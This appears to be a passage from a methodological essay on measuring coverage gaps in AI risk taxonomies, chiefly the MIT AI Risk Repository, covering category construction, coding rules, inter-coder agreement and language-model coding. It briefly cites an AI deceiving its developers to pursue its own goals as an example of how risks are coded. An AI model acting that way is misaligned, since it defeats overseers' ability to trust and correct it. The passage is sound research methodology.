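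The repository includes a risk only if it is a category or subcategory in the framework's own scheme. This rule excludes a remark about AI welfare in the introduction but includes a heading with a single sentence under it.

Bello and Hastings (2026) used a stricter criterion in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, a review of writing about employees who use personal accounts on services such as ChatGPT for work. They counted a risk only when a study "substantively examined" it. Of the 30 documents they collected, 6 were standards or frameworks that they treated as objects of analysis, so they calculated the risk percentages from the other 24.

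Exposure of private data appears in 14 of those 24 studies (58%) and bias in 6 (25%). With all 30 documents as the denominator, the shares would fall to 47% and 20%. Bello and Hastings did use all 30 when they counted how many documents seriously engage with each governance framework. For that count too, a citation alone was not enough.

The rule sets no minimum length or depth, so two readers could disagree about what counts as substantive. The paper also doesn't publish a second count that includes passing mentions. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the 25% for bias means that few studies discuss bias at all or that many mention it briefly.

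A graded scale keeps this information. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used one to study how far researchers in AI safety and AI ethics engage with each other's work. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it names or cites the field in passing, 3 if it engages with the field's positions or makes the tension between the two a major thread, and 4 if this is its central topic. A second scale, also from 1 to 4, measures how far a paper combines the two fields' ideas. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the full texts.

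Using both scores, they classified 95.4% of 3,536 papers as disengaged from the other field. They had collected 3,555 papers but could not obtain the full text of 19, so they included those 19 only in the analyses that needed just titles and abstracts.

To analyse which risks the papers address, one researcher read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three detailed categories. This limit favours main topics. It suits research papers, which usually have one or two, but would suit risk taxonomies badly. The median framework in the MIT repository covers eight subdomains, so a limit of three would discard more than half of its coverage. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers 18, and AI welfare would probably not be among the three that remained.

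A reviewer without time to reread every document might use the number of entries as a rough test of substance and require at least two per framework. This rule would lower the repository shares given above. If AI welfare has three entries in two frameworks, only one framework would pass, and AI welfare's share would fall to 1%. Unequal performance has 17 entries in 12 frameworks. Each framework has at least one entry, which leaves five, so at most five frameworks could pass. The share for unequal performance would drop from 16% to 7% or less, no higher than the current share for multi-agent risks.

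This test would mostly penalise brevity. It would fail a framework with one careful page on unequal performance and pass one with only two bare headings on it. It would be better to check the text itself, for example for an explanation of how the harm comes about or a case of it. This takes longer, but the quotations and page numbers in the database show reviewers where to look.

### Matching the unit to the question

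Framework share is the right measure for checking whether general taxonomies leave out a risk. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. For a developer who relied on a single published framework instead, framework share estimates how likely that framework is to omit each subdomain.

The plain number of entries is more useful to someone looking for material. Slattery and colleagues also suggest that auditors draw on the repository's examples when designing tests. An auditor of a system with many interacting agents has about 53 entries to work from, and it matters little that they come from only five documents. The auditor doesn't need the entry share, because the number of entries on other subjects is irrelevant to this task.

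Long lists distort entry share, although it seems suited to measuring how much attention writers give a subject. A fairer measure gives every framework equal weight. The reviewer calculates the percentage of each framework's entries that fall in a category, then averages these percentages across frameworks. In the invented table, multi-agent risks make up all of Framework E's entries and none of the others', so their average is 20%, compared with an entry share of 32%. Cyberattacks average 17.5% and remain the lowest category, but the large gap between the two shrinks to 2.5 percentage points.

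Equal weighting also distorts the results, because a specialist document gives its whole weight to one subject. Hammond and colleagues' report would by itself give multi-agent risks an average share of 1.4% in the repository (1 of 72 frameworks with usable entries), however many rows the extractor made from it. None of these measures shows how well a subject is understood. To assess this, a reviewer has to judge the depth of each discussion, and should publish the count of all mentions beside the count of substantive ones.

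## Building the categories

Once the entries are in a spreadsheet, the reviewer needs categories to sort them into, and the choice of categories determines which gaps the reviewer can find. For example, the scheme that Slattery and colleagues built has no subdomain for harm to animals, so there is no coverage percentage for it, although one of the 74 frameworks is entirely about that harm.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

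A reviewer can borrow categories from an existing scheme, but some entries won't fit them. Grouping all the entries from scratch solves that problem and takes much longer. Slattery and colleagues chose a compromise called best-fit framework synthesis. Carroll, Booth and Cooper demonstrated it in 2011, in a review of people's views on taking substances that might prevent disease, and Carroll and other colleagues refined it in 2013. The procedure has five steps:

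1. Collect published schemes on the subject and choose the one that best suits the purpose.
2. Code the entries against that scheme.
3. Set aside the entries that don't fit and look for common themes among them.
4. Revise the scheme to make room for those themes by rewording, adding, merging, splitting or moving categories.
5. Code entries with the revised scheme, and return to step 3 until all the relevant entries have a place.

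Suppose a starting scheme has categories for privacy and misinformation, and six out of ten entries fit them. Three of the other four are about robots injuring people, and one is about the electricity that data centres use. The reviewer adds a category for physical injury. The procedure then allows the reviewer either to give the electricity entry its own category or to widen the new category to "physical and environmental harm". The published table will show electricity use as a gap only if it has its own category.

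Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting scheme shapes how the entries are interpreted, and that the result may differ from how the original authors saw their subject. They tried to limit this by coding each entry according to its exact wording. That guards against misreading an entry, but the categories already on the list still influence how it is coded.

The coders went through the procedure twice because some documents sort risks by cause and others by kind of harm. A heading such as "diffusion of responsibility" doesn't belong in the same list as "privacy". The Causal Taxonomy was developed from a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy. The coders found that scheme's heading "cause" too broad to apply, since it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with the question of who or what causes the risk.

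### From language models to AI in general

For the Domain Taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues started from the *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It has six areas and 20 subcategories, ten for risks that people had already observed and ten for risks that the DeepMind group anticipated. Slattery's group chose this taxonomy because it was comprehensive, it and its sister papers were among the most cited in the review, and its categories seemed common in other taxonomies.

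One of the reviewers then coded the 777 entries of the first version in three rounds and discussed the results with co-authors after each.

| Stage | Entries coded | Main changes | Subcategories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scheme | none | none | 20 |
| Round 1 | 100 | New domain for the capability and safety of AI systems; new subcategories for security, race dynamics and governance failure; four subcategories on human-computer interaction reduced to two | 24 |
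| Round 2 | 100 | Discrimination merged with misrepresentation; lethal autonomous weapons lost their subcategory; labels widened beyond language models | 22 |
| Round 3 | 577 | Dangerous capabilities split from AI pursuing its own goals | 23 |
| Version 3 (2025) | not stated | Multi-agent risks added | 24 |

The new domain was the largest change. In the first 100 entries, the risks that most often did not fit the scheme were failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance among AI developers. The scheme was about what language models output to their users, so it barely covered any of these.

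The records are slightly inconsistent about when the reviewers added the AI welfare subcategory. The change log lists it as an addition after the second round, but the draft from after the first round already has a subcategory called "AI sentience and rights". The reviewers probably created it early and renamed it later. They call it a "minor theme" and put it in the system-safety domain, reasoning that safety can also mean protecting an AI system's interests from humans.

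The last round separated what an AI system does from what it can do. A system that deceives its developers to pursue its own goal now belongs under misaligned goals, and the ability to deceive belongs under dangerous capabilities.

The starting scheme affected the results. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper covers 13 of the final 24 subdomains, so revisions added the other 11. On average, 42% of frameworks cover an inherited subdomain, compared with 28% for an added one. Four of the five least-covered subdomains are added ones.

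Part of this difference is real, because the reviewers picked a scheme whose categories seemed common, so rarer subjects were bound to be added later. But the reviewers also broadened the inherited categories to fit more entries. "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" became "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which now has the second-highest framework share in the repository, at 60%. A framework that mentions only bioweapons would not have counted under the original heading.

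### Broad and narrow categories

The average framework covers 67% of the seven domains, but the median framework covers only 33% of the 24 subdomains. Both figures describe the same entries in the same documents, but the subdomains divide them more finely. A reviewer who published only the domain figures could conclude that existing taxonomies are fairly complete.

*Embodied AI*, a 2025 paper by Perlo and colleagues on robots and other AI systems with bodies, covers all seven domains but only nine subdomains. Its breadth is therefore 100% when measured by domain and 38% when measured by subdomain, which makes it an extreme case. It is one of thirteen frameworks that cover every domain.

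Merging categories can never lower framework share. If *p* and *q* are the framework shares of two categories, then:

larger of *p* and *q* ≤ share of the merged category ≤ *p* + *q*

When two subjects are merged into one category, the share of frameworks that cover the merged category depends on how much the coverage of the two subjects overlaps. If *p* and *q* are the shares that cover each subject, the merged share equals the larger of *p* and *q* when every framework that covers the less common subject also covers the more common one. It rises to *p* + *q* when no framework covers both.

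For example, two frameworks cover AI welfare and five cover multi-agent risks. The systemic-risk taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers both, so a merged category would appear in six frameworks, or 8%. If AI welfare were instead merged with the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, the best-known gap in the repository would disappear without changing any other number. Both frameworks that cover AI welfare also cover that subdomain, so its share would stay at 49%.

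Splitting a category, by contrast, can make coverage look lower. Of the 19 frameworks that cover dangerous capabilities, 17 also cover AI pursuing its own goals. If the reviewers had kept the two together, the combined subdomain would appear in about half of the frameworks. After the split, AI pursuing its own goals still appears in 49%, but dangerous capabilities appear in 26%, which looks like moderate neglect.

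The 24 subdomains also differ in breadth. "Lack of capability or robustness", with a share of 56%, covers systems that lack a skill, fail in unfamiliar conditions, can be upset by small changes in the input, or have design errors. Splitting these into four categories would probably give each a lower share. AI welfare, at 3%, is a single narrow question, so some of the difference between the two shares comes from breadth. Breadth can't explain most of the difference, since even four equal categories with no overlap would have 14% each.

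Broad categories also cause trouble for people who use them. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked 26 workers to each classify five workplace risks from AI agents, using three schemes. With the MIT Domain Taxonomy, the workers put 52% of the risks into the system-safety domain. All the risks came from agents at work, and a more varied set would presumably spread out more. Still, a domain that takes in half of such a sample will appear in most frameworks almost regardless of what they include about AI failures, so its 78% share is weak evidence that they cover those failures well.

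### Hazards inside other categories

When an entry describes a hazard that has no category of its own, the coder may put it in the nearest available one. This adds one framework to that category's count and leaves the hazard without a count of its own.

Coghlan and Parker's 2023 framework covers harm to nonhuman animals. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary, it distinguishes intentional harms, which society may accept or condemn, from unintentional ones, which may be direct or indirect. It also includes benefits that animals miss out on. The coverage matrix records all of this as one cross under environmental harm. The repository defines that subdomain by the energy use of data centres and the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware, and neither the short definition nor the longer description mentions animals.

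Without the cross, the 38% share for environmental harm would fall by only about one percentage point. But a separate subdomain for animals might contain only this one framework, which would give it a share of 1% and make it a larger gap than AI welfare. Other frameworks may also have entries about animals, but the matrix doesn't show this, so a reader would have to search the text of the entries.

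The Causal Taxonomy keeps some of the information that the Domain Taxonomy loses here. Coghlan and Parker's entries include both intentional and unintentional harms, so a reader who filters the environmental harm subdomain for intentional risks should find some of their entries. Intentional risks make up 10% of that subdomain, and the reader would have to read each entry to tell whether it concerns pollution or cruelty.

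Lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets without human oversight, had their own subcategory in the system-safety domain in the second draft. The third draft dropped it, but the removal isn't among the two changes the log lists for that round. The final scheme mentions these weapons as an example in the malicious-use domain, under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

Slattery and colleagues defend this placement elsewhere. They accept that an autonomous weapon can fail like any other AI system and cause harm its operators never intended, but in most cases they attribute the risk to deliberate decisions by the people who control the weapon. That is a reasonable coding rule, but the resulting 60% share is for a subdomain that also includes malware and bioweapons. The reviewers' description of the subdomain cites three frameworks when it discusses autonomous weapons and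 armed drones. If those were the only ones, a separate category would have a share of 4%. The citations are examples, so the true figure is probably higher, but the published table doesn't give it.

Under this method, a rare hazard that resembles a common one tends to lose its category, so the published gaps are more likely to be hazards that resemble no others. Entries on AI welfare fitted nowhere else, so the reviewers had to create a category for them, and its low share became a headline. Entries on autonomous weapons could go under weapons in general, so they didn't need a category of their own.

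Two more mergers could hide gaps in the same way. The starting scheme had a separate subcategory for illegitimate surveillance and censorship. The final scheme combines surveillance with disinformation, and that combined subdomain appears in 51% of frameworks. The subdomain for fraud and targeted manipulation includes sexual deepfakes and student plagiarism as well as financial scams. Its 37% share would be the same even if nearly all of those frameworks mentioned only student plagiarism. The database keeps the original wording of each entry, so a reviewer could label such topics within a subdomain and publish a count for each without changing the scheme.

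### A category added in 2025

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) posted *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February, after the first two versions of the repository had come out. Version 3 followed in April with a subdomain for multi-agent risks. The reviewers' description of the subdomain follows the report closely, using the same three kinds of failure and borrowing an example of poor coordination. In that example, AI driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them had the goal of clearing a path.

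All five frameworks that cover the subdomain are among the last 18 that the reviewers added, and they make up 28% of that group. If the five had been picked at random from the 72 frameworks with usable risks, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,600. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, and probably reflects a change in what people write, a change in how the reviewers coded it, or both.

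The coding explanation depends on whether anyone rechecked the 56 earlier frameworks after the new subdomain was added. During the second round in 2024, the coder rechecked the entries from the first round. Slattery and colleagues don't mention a similar check for the 2025 addition, and neither does the MIT AI Risk Initiative in its account of version 4. The initiative's description of its update process covers only the extraction and coding of new documents. It is unclear whether the reviewers recoded the older entries, but if they didn't, a count of zero in the 56 frameworks would be expected.

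The dates of the frameworks offer a partial test. Anwar and colleagues' research agenda, one of the five, came out in April 2024, before the repository opened. If the reviewers had included it in the first version, they would have had to put its entries on multi-agent failures in some other subdomain. Among the frameworks dated 2024, 2 of the 6 that the reviewers added after creating the subdomain cover multi-agent risks, compared with none of the 14 with usable risks that they added earlier. The year of publication can't explain that difference, but chance could, since a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

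Interest in the subject also seems to have grown. Dangerous capabilities, a neighbouring subject, has had its own subdomain since 2024, so coding practice should have affected it less. It appears in 13 of the first 56 frameworks (23%) and 6 of the last 18 (33%), which suggests that the later documents focus more on advanced AI, perhaps because they are newer or because experts recommended different ones. But the rise from zero to 28% is much steeper, and the late addition of the category probably explains at least part of it.

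Rereading the older entries would settle the matter. If just five of the 54 earlier frameworks with usable risks discuss multi-agent risks, the share of frameworks covering them would double to 14%, close to the 16% for unequal performance across groups. One candidate is Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 survey of the long-term impacts of AI, which covers cooperation as one of its five subjects. The reviewers marked it for nine subdomains, but multi-agent risks was not yet an option.

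Until somebody does this, the clearest way to report the figure is to give both denominators. The 7% includes the older frameworks as if the reviewers had checked them for the subject. The 28% includes only frameworks that they coded with the category available. These are mostly recent and all came from experts' recommendations, so the 28% probably overstates how common the subject is in the literature as a whole.

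### Hazards that no framework mentions

If all the categories come from the documents, each one must appear in at least one document, so the lowest possible framework share in a collection of 74 is 1 in 74, or 1.4%. A hazard that none of the documents lists has no category, so it is never recorded at 0%. It will be absent from the list of gaps even if it is more neglected than AI welfare.

AI welfare nearly went without a category. In the first version of the repository, only Meek and colleagues' 2016 literature review covered it. If the database search had missed that paper, the reviewers would have had no reason to create the subdomain. They would then have reported no gap for AI welfare in 2024, even though their collection would have contained nothing about it. The subject would first have appeared in 2025, when they added the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues.

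Adding one document about a neglected hazard can create a gap where the table previously had none, so a reader comparing the two versions might think the problem had got worse. Statistical methods can estimate roughly how many categories a collection has missed, but they can't identify those categories.

To show that no framework covers a category of risk, the reviewer has to choose that category before looking for it in the frameworks. It could come from accident reports, interviews or another field. Veterinary ethics, for instance, would suggest a category for harm to animals, and the reviewer could then report that no framework, or only one, covers it.

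### A scheme built from job tasks

La Malfa and colleagues took this approach to AI agents at work. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 roles in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. For each task, they asked the language model GPT-4o mini for up to five ways an agent could cause harm. The prompt told it to consider the agent's technical capabilities, its dealings with workers, and the wider effects on organisations and society. They obtained 8,356 scenarios.

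The researchers recruited 45 workers from ten of the roles, and each worker rated ten scenarios about their own job. Their plausibility ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5. A second language model rated all 8,356 scenarios and gave an average of 4.81.

To build categories, La Malfa and colleagues added 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from a study in which researchers provoked AI agents into misbehaving. They matched everything to Li and colleagues' taxonomy of generative AI risks, looked for themes among the scenarios that didn't fit, and added categories and subcategories for those themes. This is essentially best-fit synthesis, except that most of the material came from job tasks. The final scheme has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

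They then looked for each of the 15 categories in ten established classifications. They recorded a full match if a classification had a category that directly represented theirs, a partial match if it covered only part of theirs, and no match if it lacked the risk. The main text doesn't report how often two people would agree on these labels. The ten include AIR 2024, Hammond and colleagues' report and the MIT repository. The repository's 74 documents include five of the other nine, so the ten results are not fully independent.

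Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten classifications, and physical risks in seven. At the other end, La Malfa and colleagues found these gaps:

- **Operational failures**, such as an agent halting production, had no full match anywhere and were absent from eight classifications.
- **Strategic failures** also had no full match, and were absent from seven.
- **Defective outputs** were absent from six.
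- **Erroneous actions**, in which an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly, had a full match in only two.
- **Manipulative behaviour** by agents had a full match only in Hammond and colleagues' report and the MIT repository.

The matching rule affects how severe these gaps look. Coverage of operational failures is 0% if only full matches count, and 20% if partial matches count too. For strategic failures, the figures are 0% and 30%. La Malfa and colleagues report both kinds of match, but their description of the gaps relies mainly on the stricter standard.

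A new scheme is biased toward finding gaps, the opposite of one drawn from existing frameworks. Its makers add a category where an older scheme has no good match, then look for that category in other older schemes. They are likely to find it missing there too, partly because they drew its boundaries themselves. For example, an agent that gives a worker bad advice would fit the repository's subdomain for lack of capability or robustness, which 56% of its frameworks cover. La Malfa and colleagues define their category of erroneous actions more narrowly, by what an agent interprets, recommends and does, and they count general statements about inaccurate models as partial matches at best. The older taxonomies discuss wrong outputs but rarely divide the subject this way.

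The categories a taxonomy needs also depend on its purpose. Operational and strategic failures mainly cause losses for the organisation that uses the agent, so an author writing about harm to the public has little reason to give them a heading. If a company relied on that taxonomy for its own risk register, the register would have a serious omission.

Only 0.4% of La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios concern harm to the functioning of society, although seven of the ten older classifications fully cover it. They attribute the low figure to their method, because they asked about individual job tasks, and don't treat it as evidence that such harm is unimportant. Gaps in the older classifications should be read the same way, because their makers asked different questions.

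A scheme built from outside the literature can also omit a risk, which hides any lack of coverage of it. The job tasks produced no scenario about geopolitical and security risks, and that category exists only because the researchers also used incident reports. The language model may miss other risks too, since it learned about AI risks largely from what people have written. The second model gave the scenarios an average of 1.80 out of 5 for originality, while the workers gave them 2.96. La Malfa and colleagues themselves ask whether some kinds of risk are so new that a language model would struggle to suggest them.

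Their comparison also looks only for the new workplace scheme's risks in the older schemes, and not the other way round. None of the new scheme's 15 categories is named for privacy, which 56% of the repository's frameworks cover, or for AI welfare. Some of its 44 subcategories may deal with privacy, but looking for each of the 24 MIT subdomains in the new scheme would show what it lacks.

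## Assigning risks to categories and checking the coding

Three of the repository's authors assigned its entries to categories. Each entry had a single coder, who discussed it with the team where that seemed useful, so most of the published codes probably rest on one person's judgement.

### The coding rules

Slattery and colleagues kept to the original authors' wording when coding, as they had during extraction, and tried not to guess what those authors meant. If a framework lists "job losses from automation" without mentioning whether employers or AI systems cause them, the coder has to leave the cause open, even if they have a view. This probably makes the coding more consistent, since two people are more likely to agree on what a sentence contains than on what its author meant. But the same risk can be coded differently if one author describes it more fully than another.

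The Causal Taxonomy codes an entry as "Other" if it fits more than one category or doesn't specify one. "Other" accounts for 21% of entries under entity, about 30% under intent and 25% under timing. These figures don't show how many of those entries describe a real mixture and how many are just vague.

The Domain Taxonomy has no "Other" category. A risk that concerns several subdomains is counted only in the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues write that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span more than one. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI risks that large companies publicly acknowledge, has several of the same authors but describes the same subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive. Giving each risk a single code makes the codes mutually exclusive, but the risks themselves can still overlap.

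### One entry on disinformation

Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as their example of an overlap, because it is relevant to both the misinformation domain and the malicious actors domain. A hypothetical entry of this kind might read: "Political groups may use language models to write false news stories, and voters may believe them."

The first half fits the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, in the malicious actors domain, while the second half fits false or misleading information, in the misinformation domain. The coder has to choose one, probably disinformation, because the repository defines false or misleading information as something that AI systems spread inadvertently. If the text had said only "AI may spread false news stories", the coder would probably have put the same concern under misinformation.

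| Coding of the entry | Malicious actors | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One code, for disinformation | One more entry, and the framework counts | No entry, and the framework counts only if it has another one on the subject |
| One code, for false information | No entry, and the framework counts only if it has another one on the subject | One more entry, and the framework counts |
| Both codes | One more entry, and the framework counts | One more entry, and the framework counts |

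Misinformation appears in 47% of frameworks, the lowest share of the seven domains, and the single-code rule may be part of the reason. Disinformation and surveillance appear in 51% of frameworks. If all of those frameworks also received a code for misinformation, its share would rise to between 51% and 98%, depending on how many already have one. The top of that range is unrealistic because some of the frameworks discuss only surveillance. But if about five more frameworks received the misinformation code and the other domains gained none, misinformation would pass human-computer interaction (52%) and no longer be the least-covered domain. Counting the rows of the coverage matrix that have a cross for disinformation but none for misinformation would narrow the range.

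Adding second codes can raise a category's framework share or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. For entry share, the reviewer has to choose a new denominator. If 300 of the 1,506 coded entries received a second code, there would be 1,806 codes. Dividing by entries gives shares that add up to about 120%, while dividing by codes counts an entry with two subjects twice. The reviewer could also count each of that entry's codes as half an entry, which keeps the total at 100%.

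Allowing a second code per entry would most increase the measured coverage of subjects that are usually raised in passing. For example, an entry about people forming attachments to chatbots might also discuss whether the chatbot can suffer. The present rule would assign that entry only to overreliance and unsafe use, not to AI welfare. With a second code, one such entry in a framework not yet counted under AI welfare would add 1.4 percentage points to that category's share, which is now 3%.

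Coders may apply only one code to a passage even when they are allowed to use several. Saeri and colleagues allow a passage to have any number of the 24 subdomains. Their worked example is a sentence from an Intel document warning that people could manipulate language models into spreading misinformation, phishing emails and other social engineering attacks. It received one label, for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and none for misinformation or disinformation.

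### What the reviewers checked

Slattery and colleagues report agreement rates of 91% and 100%, but both are from screening and measure only how often two people agreed on whether to include a document. They report no agreement rate for choosing among the 24 subdomains, which is a harder task.

Slattery and colleagues write that they have not formally tested whether independent users can categorise new risks reliably, and they call for a test with coders from outside the team. Outside coders matter because they have only the written definitions to work from, like any company or regulator that uses the scheme. The people who drew up the categories also remember how they settled the borderline cases.

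### Agreement on a rare category

Simple percentage agreement would be a poor target for such a test. If two coders each mark three of 100 entries as AI welfare, with only one entry in common, they still agree on 96% of the entries, because there are 95 that neither of them marked.

| | B marks AI welfare | B marks something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks AI welfare** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **A marks something else** | 2 | 95 | 97 |
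| **Total** | 3 | 97 | 100 |

They agree on 96 entries out of 100, almost entirely because most entries are obviously about something else. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if they used the category equally often but at random, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

By chance, both would mark an entry as AI welfare 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409 of the time. So *p*ₑ is 0.9418, and

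κ = (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.31 is usually labelled only "fair". If each coder used a category for half of the entries, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92.

Kappa for a rare category is also unstable. It would have been 0.66 if the two coders had agreed on two entries instead of one, and slightly below zero if they had agreed on none. The raw numbers are therefore worth publishing too. Here, the coders marked five different entries between them and agreed on one, which gives a Jaccard similarity (the overlap divided by everything that either coder marked) of 20%.

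Both coders in the example would publish the same entry share of 3%, although they disagree about most of the entries counted in it. Similar counts from two coders can therefore hide large differences in how they coded individual entries.

### Correcting a share for coding errors

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. To see what errors do to a framework share, a reviewer needs two quantities for each category. Sensitivity is the proportion of frameworks containing the category that the coder marks. Specificity is the proportion of frameworks without it that the coder leaves unmarked. The observed share consists of correct marks plus false ones:

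Observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

True = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to the published shares for AI welfare (3%) and unfair discrimination (63%). The error rates are invented because nobody has measured them for the repository.

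| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 3% observed | True share if 63% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.2% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0% | 69% |

With a specificity of 0.97, the coder would wrongly mark 3% of the frameworks that lack a category as covering it. These errors alone could produce the whole observed share for AI welfare, whatever the sensitivity, but they would hardly change the result for discrimination. The repository has about 21 coded entries per framework, so wrongly assigning just one entry in 700 to AI welfare would give about 3% of frameworks a false mark.

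In this case, though, false marks are easy to check for, because AI welfare probably has only three entries and anyone can read them in the database. If all three belong there, the specificity is 1 and the only errors are misses, so the true share among these documents is at least 3%. Misses are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 1,500 coded entries.

Misses also affect rare categories more than common ones. Suppose a coder has a 60% chance of recognising each entry on any subject, independently of the others. If a framework has five entries on toxic content, the average for frameworks that cover it, the coder has a 99% chance of recognising at least one. If a framework has a single entry on AI welfare, the chance is 60%. The coder would therefore report nearly the right share of frameworks covering toxic content, but far too low a share covering AI welfare.

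### Coding by language models

Researchers have used language models for much of the coding of incident reports, laws and company documents, because a small team can read 1,725 entries but can't easily read thousands of these texts.

Saeri and colleagues searched company documents for 165 terms related to AI and its risks and found 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 first classified each passage by whether it acknowledged any AI risk. It then labelled those that did with one or more of the 24 subdomains, giving a supporting quotation and a confidence rating for each label. A person reviewed the labels for every combination of company and risk and could consult the original documents. This is more checking than most such projects do. A reviewer who starts from the model's labels will find false labels more easily than missing ones, so the review probably improves specificity more than sensitivity.

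Much of the work is writing rules to prevent mistakes the model might make. Saeri and colleagues told it to ignore outsiders' views, such as shareholder proposals, and to ignore general phrases such as "privacy concerns" unless the company linked them to AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which classifies annual reports, has a rule that ordinary workflow automation and AI assistants that support human decisions don't count as agentic AI.

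Rules of this kind involve a trade-off between misses and false marks, and so does the choice of threshold. *The AI Risk Observatory* grades each risk label from 1 to 3 by how explicit the passage is. For 2025, 41.2% of reports have a risk label of any grade, and 30.3% have an explicit one. A researcher could defend either figure as the share of companies that report AI risks.

### Ten incidents

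The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives the fullest published comparison of models on the repository's own categories. The tracker sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents using five schemes, including the domains and subdomains, then resolved their disagreements. The initiative compared eight models' classifications with the resulting consensus.

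The reviewers often disagreed at first. For schemes with an ordered scale, the initiative used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement more than a small one. The two reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, domain and cause. On subdomain, the models that fell short did so by about one incident. On the AI Act scale, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance.

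To fix this, Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their AI Act ratings and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every scheme. However, the initiative tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, which tends to overstate performance. It plans to set aside other human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

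A model can also beat the human baseline while being less accurate than the reviewers, because the initiative compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the consensus. Suppose the consensus is always right, and each reviewer alone is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The reviewers would agree on about 64% of incidents, plus a few on which they made the same mistake. A model that matched the consensus on 70% of incidents would beat this baseline, even though each reviewer was right on 80%.

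For rare categories, the choice of incidents matters most. The ten test incidents included one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common domains, so at least 14 of the 24 subdomains had no test case. The system-safety domain has six subdomains but only two test incidents, so a model could have passed even if it never recognised a multi-agent failure.

The initiative measured how often each model gave the same answer when it classified an incident three times. On average, Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so 69% of the time. High consistency reduces random variation in the counts, but a consistent model can still misapply a category in the same way every time.

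### An error in one category

This happened when the initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had a model rate about 1,000 governance documents, such as laws and standards, on their coverage of each of the 24 subdomains. A rating of 1 means no coverage, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a clear description of measures against the risk. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

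Governance failure ranked among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on this result because the model did not apply the category accurately enough. The Initiative explains elsewhere that the model tends to code a text as covering this risk whenever it contains language about governance. Almost every law contains such language, but a law can set up an oversight board, for example, without mentioning the risk that governance will fail.

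Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, describe a scoring rule meant to prevent this mistake, which counts a document only if it explains how governance structures could fail or become ineffective. Under this rule, 267 of the 684 federal documents (39%) still count as covering governance failure, the second-highest number of any subdomain. Their account of the validation gives no separate agreement figure for this category, so it is hard to tell how much of the error remains.

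Suppose the model catches every real case of governance failure but has a specificity of 0.8 for that subdomain, and makes no mistakes on the other 23. The true share would be 24%, not 39%. The model would wrongly assign governance failure to about 15% of documents, but its accuracy across all 24 subdomains would still be 99.4%, so a reviewer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

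The same test provides little evidence about the least-covered risks. Multi-agent risks appear in 9 of the 684 federal documents. If the researchers had picked their six test documents at random from these, they would have had about an 8% chance of including at least one of the nine. AI welfare appears in none of the 684. This zero would be fairly reliable if the model's errors were random, because even with a sensitivity of 0.5, the model would have had only about one chance in 1,000 of missing all of ten relevant documents. But errors from misinterpreting a category aren't random, as governance failure shows, and a model applying the wrong definition of AI welfare could have missed all ten.

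The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses documents collected up to March 2026, reports that systematic validation is still under way and that it uses spot-checks in the meantime. Spot-checks of documents that the model marked can reveal false marks, but finding misses requires reading documents that it left unmarked.

### Larger tests

Saeri and colleagues tested their model on a random sample of 500 passages, stratified by whether a passage acknowledged any risk. They compared the model with individual people, and people with each other, which is fairer than comparing the model with a consensus.

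| Task | Measure | Model and human | Two humans |
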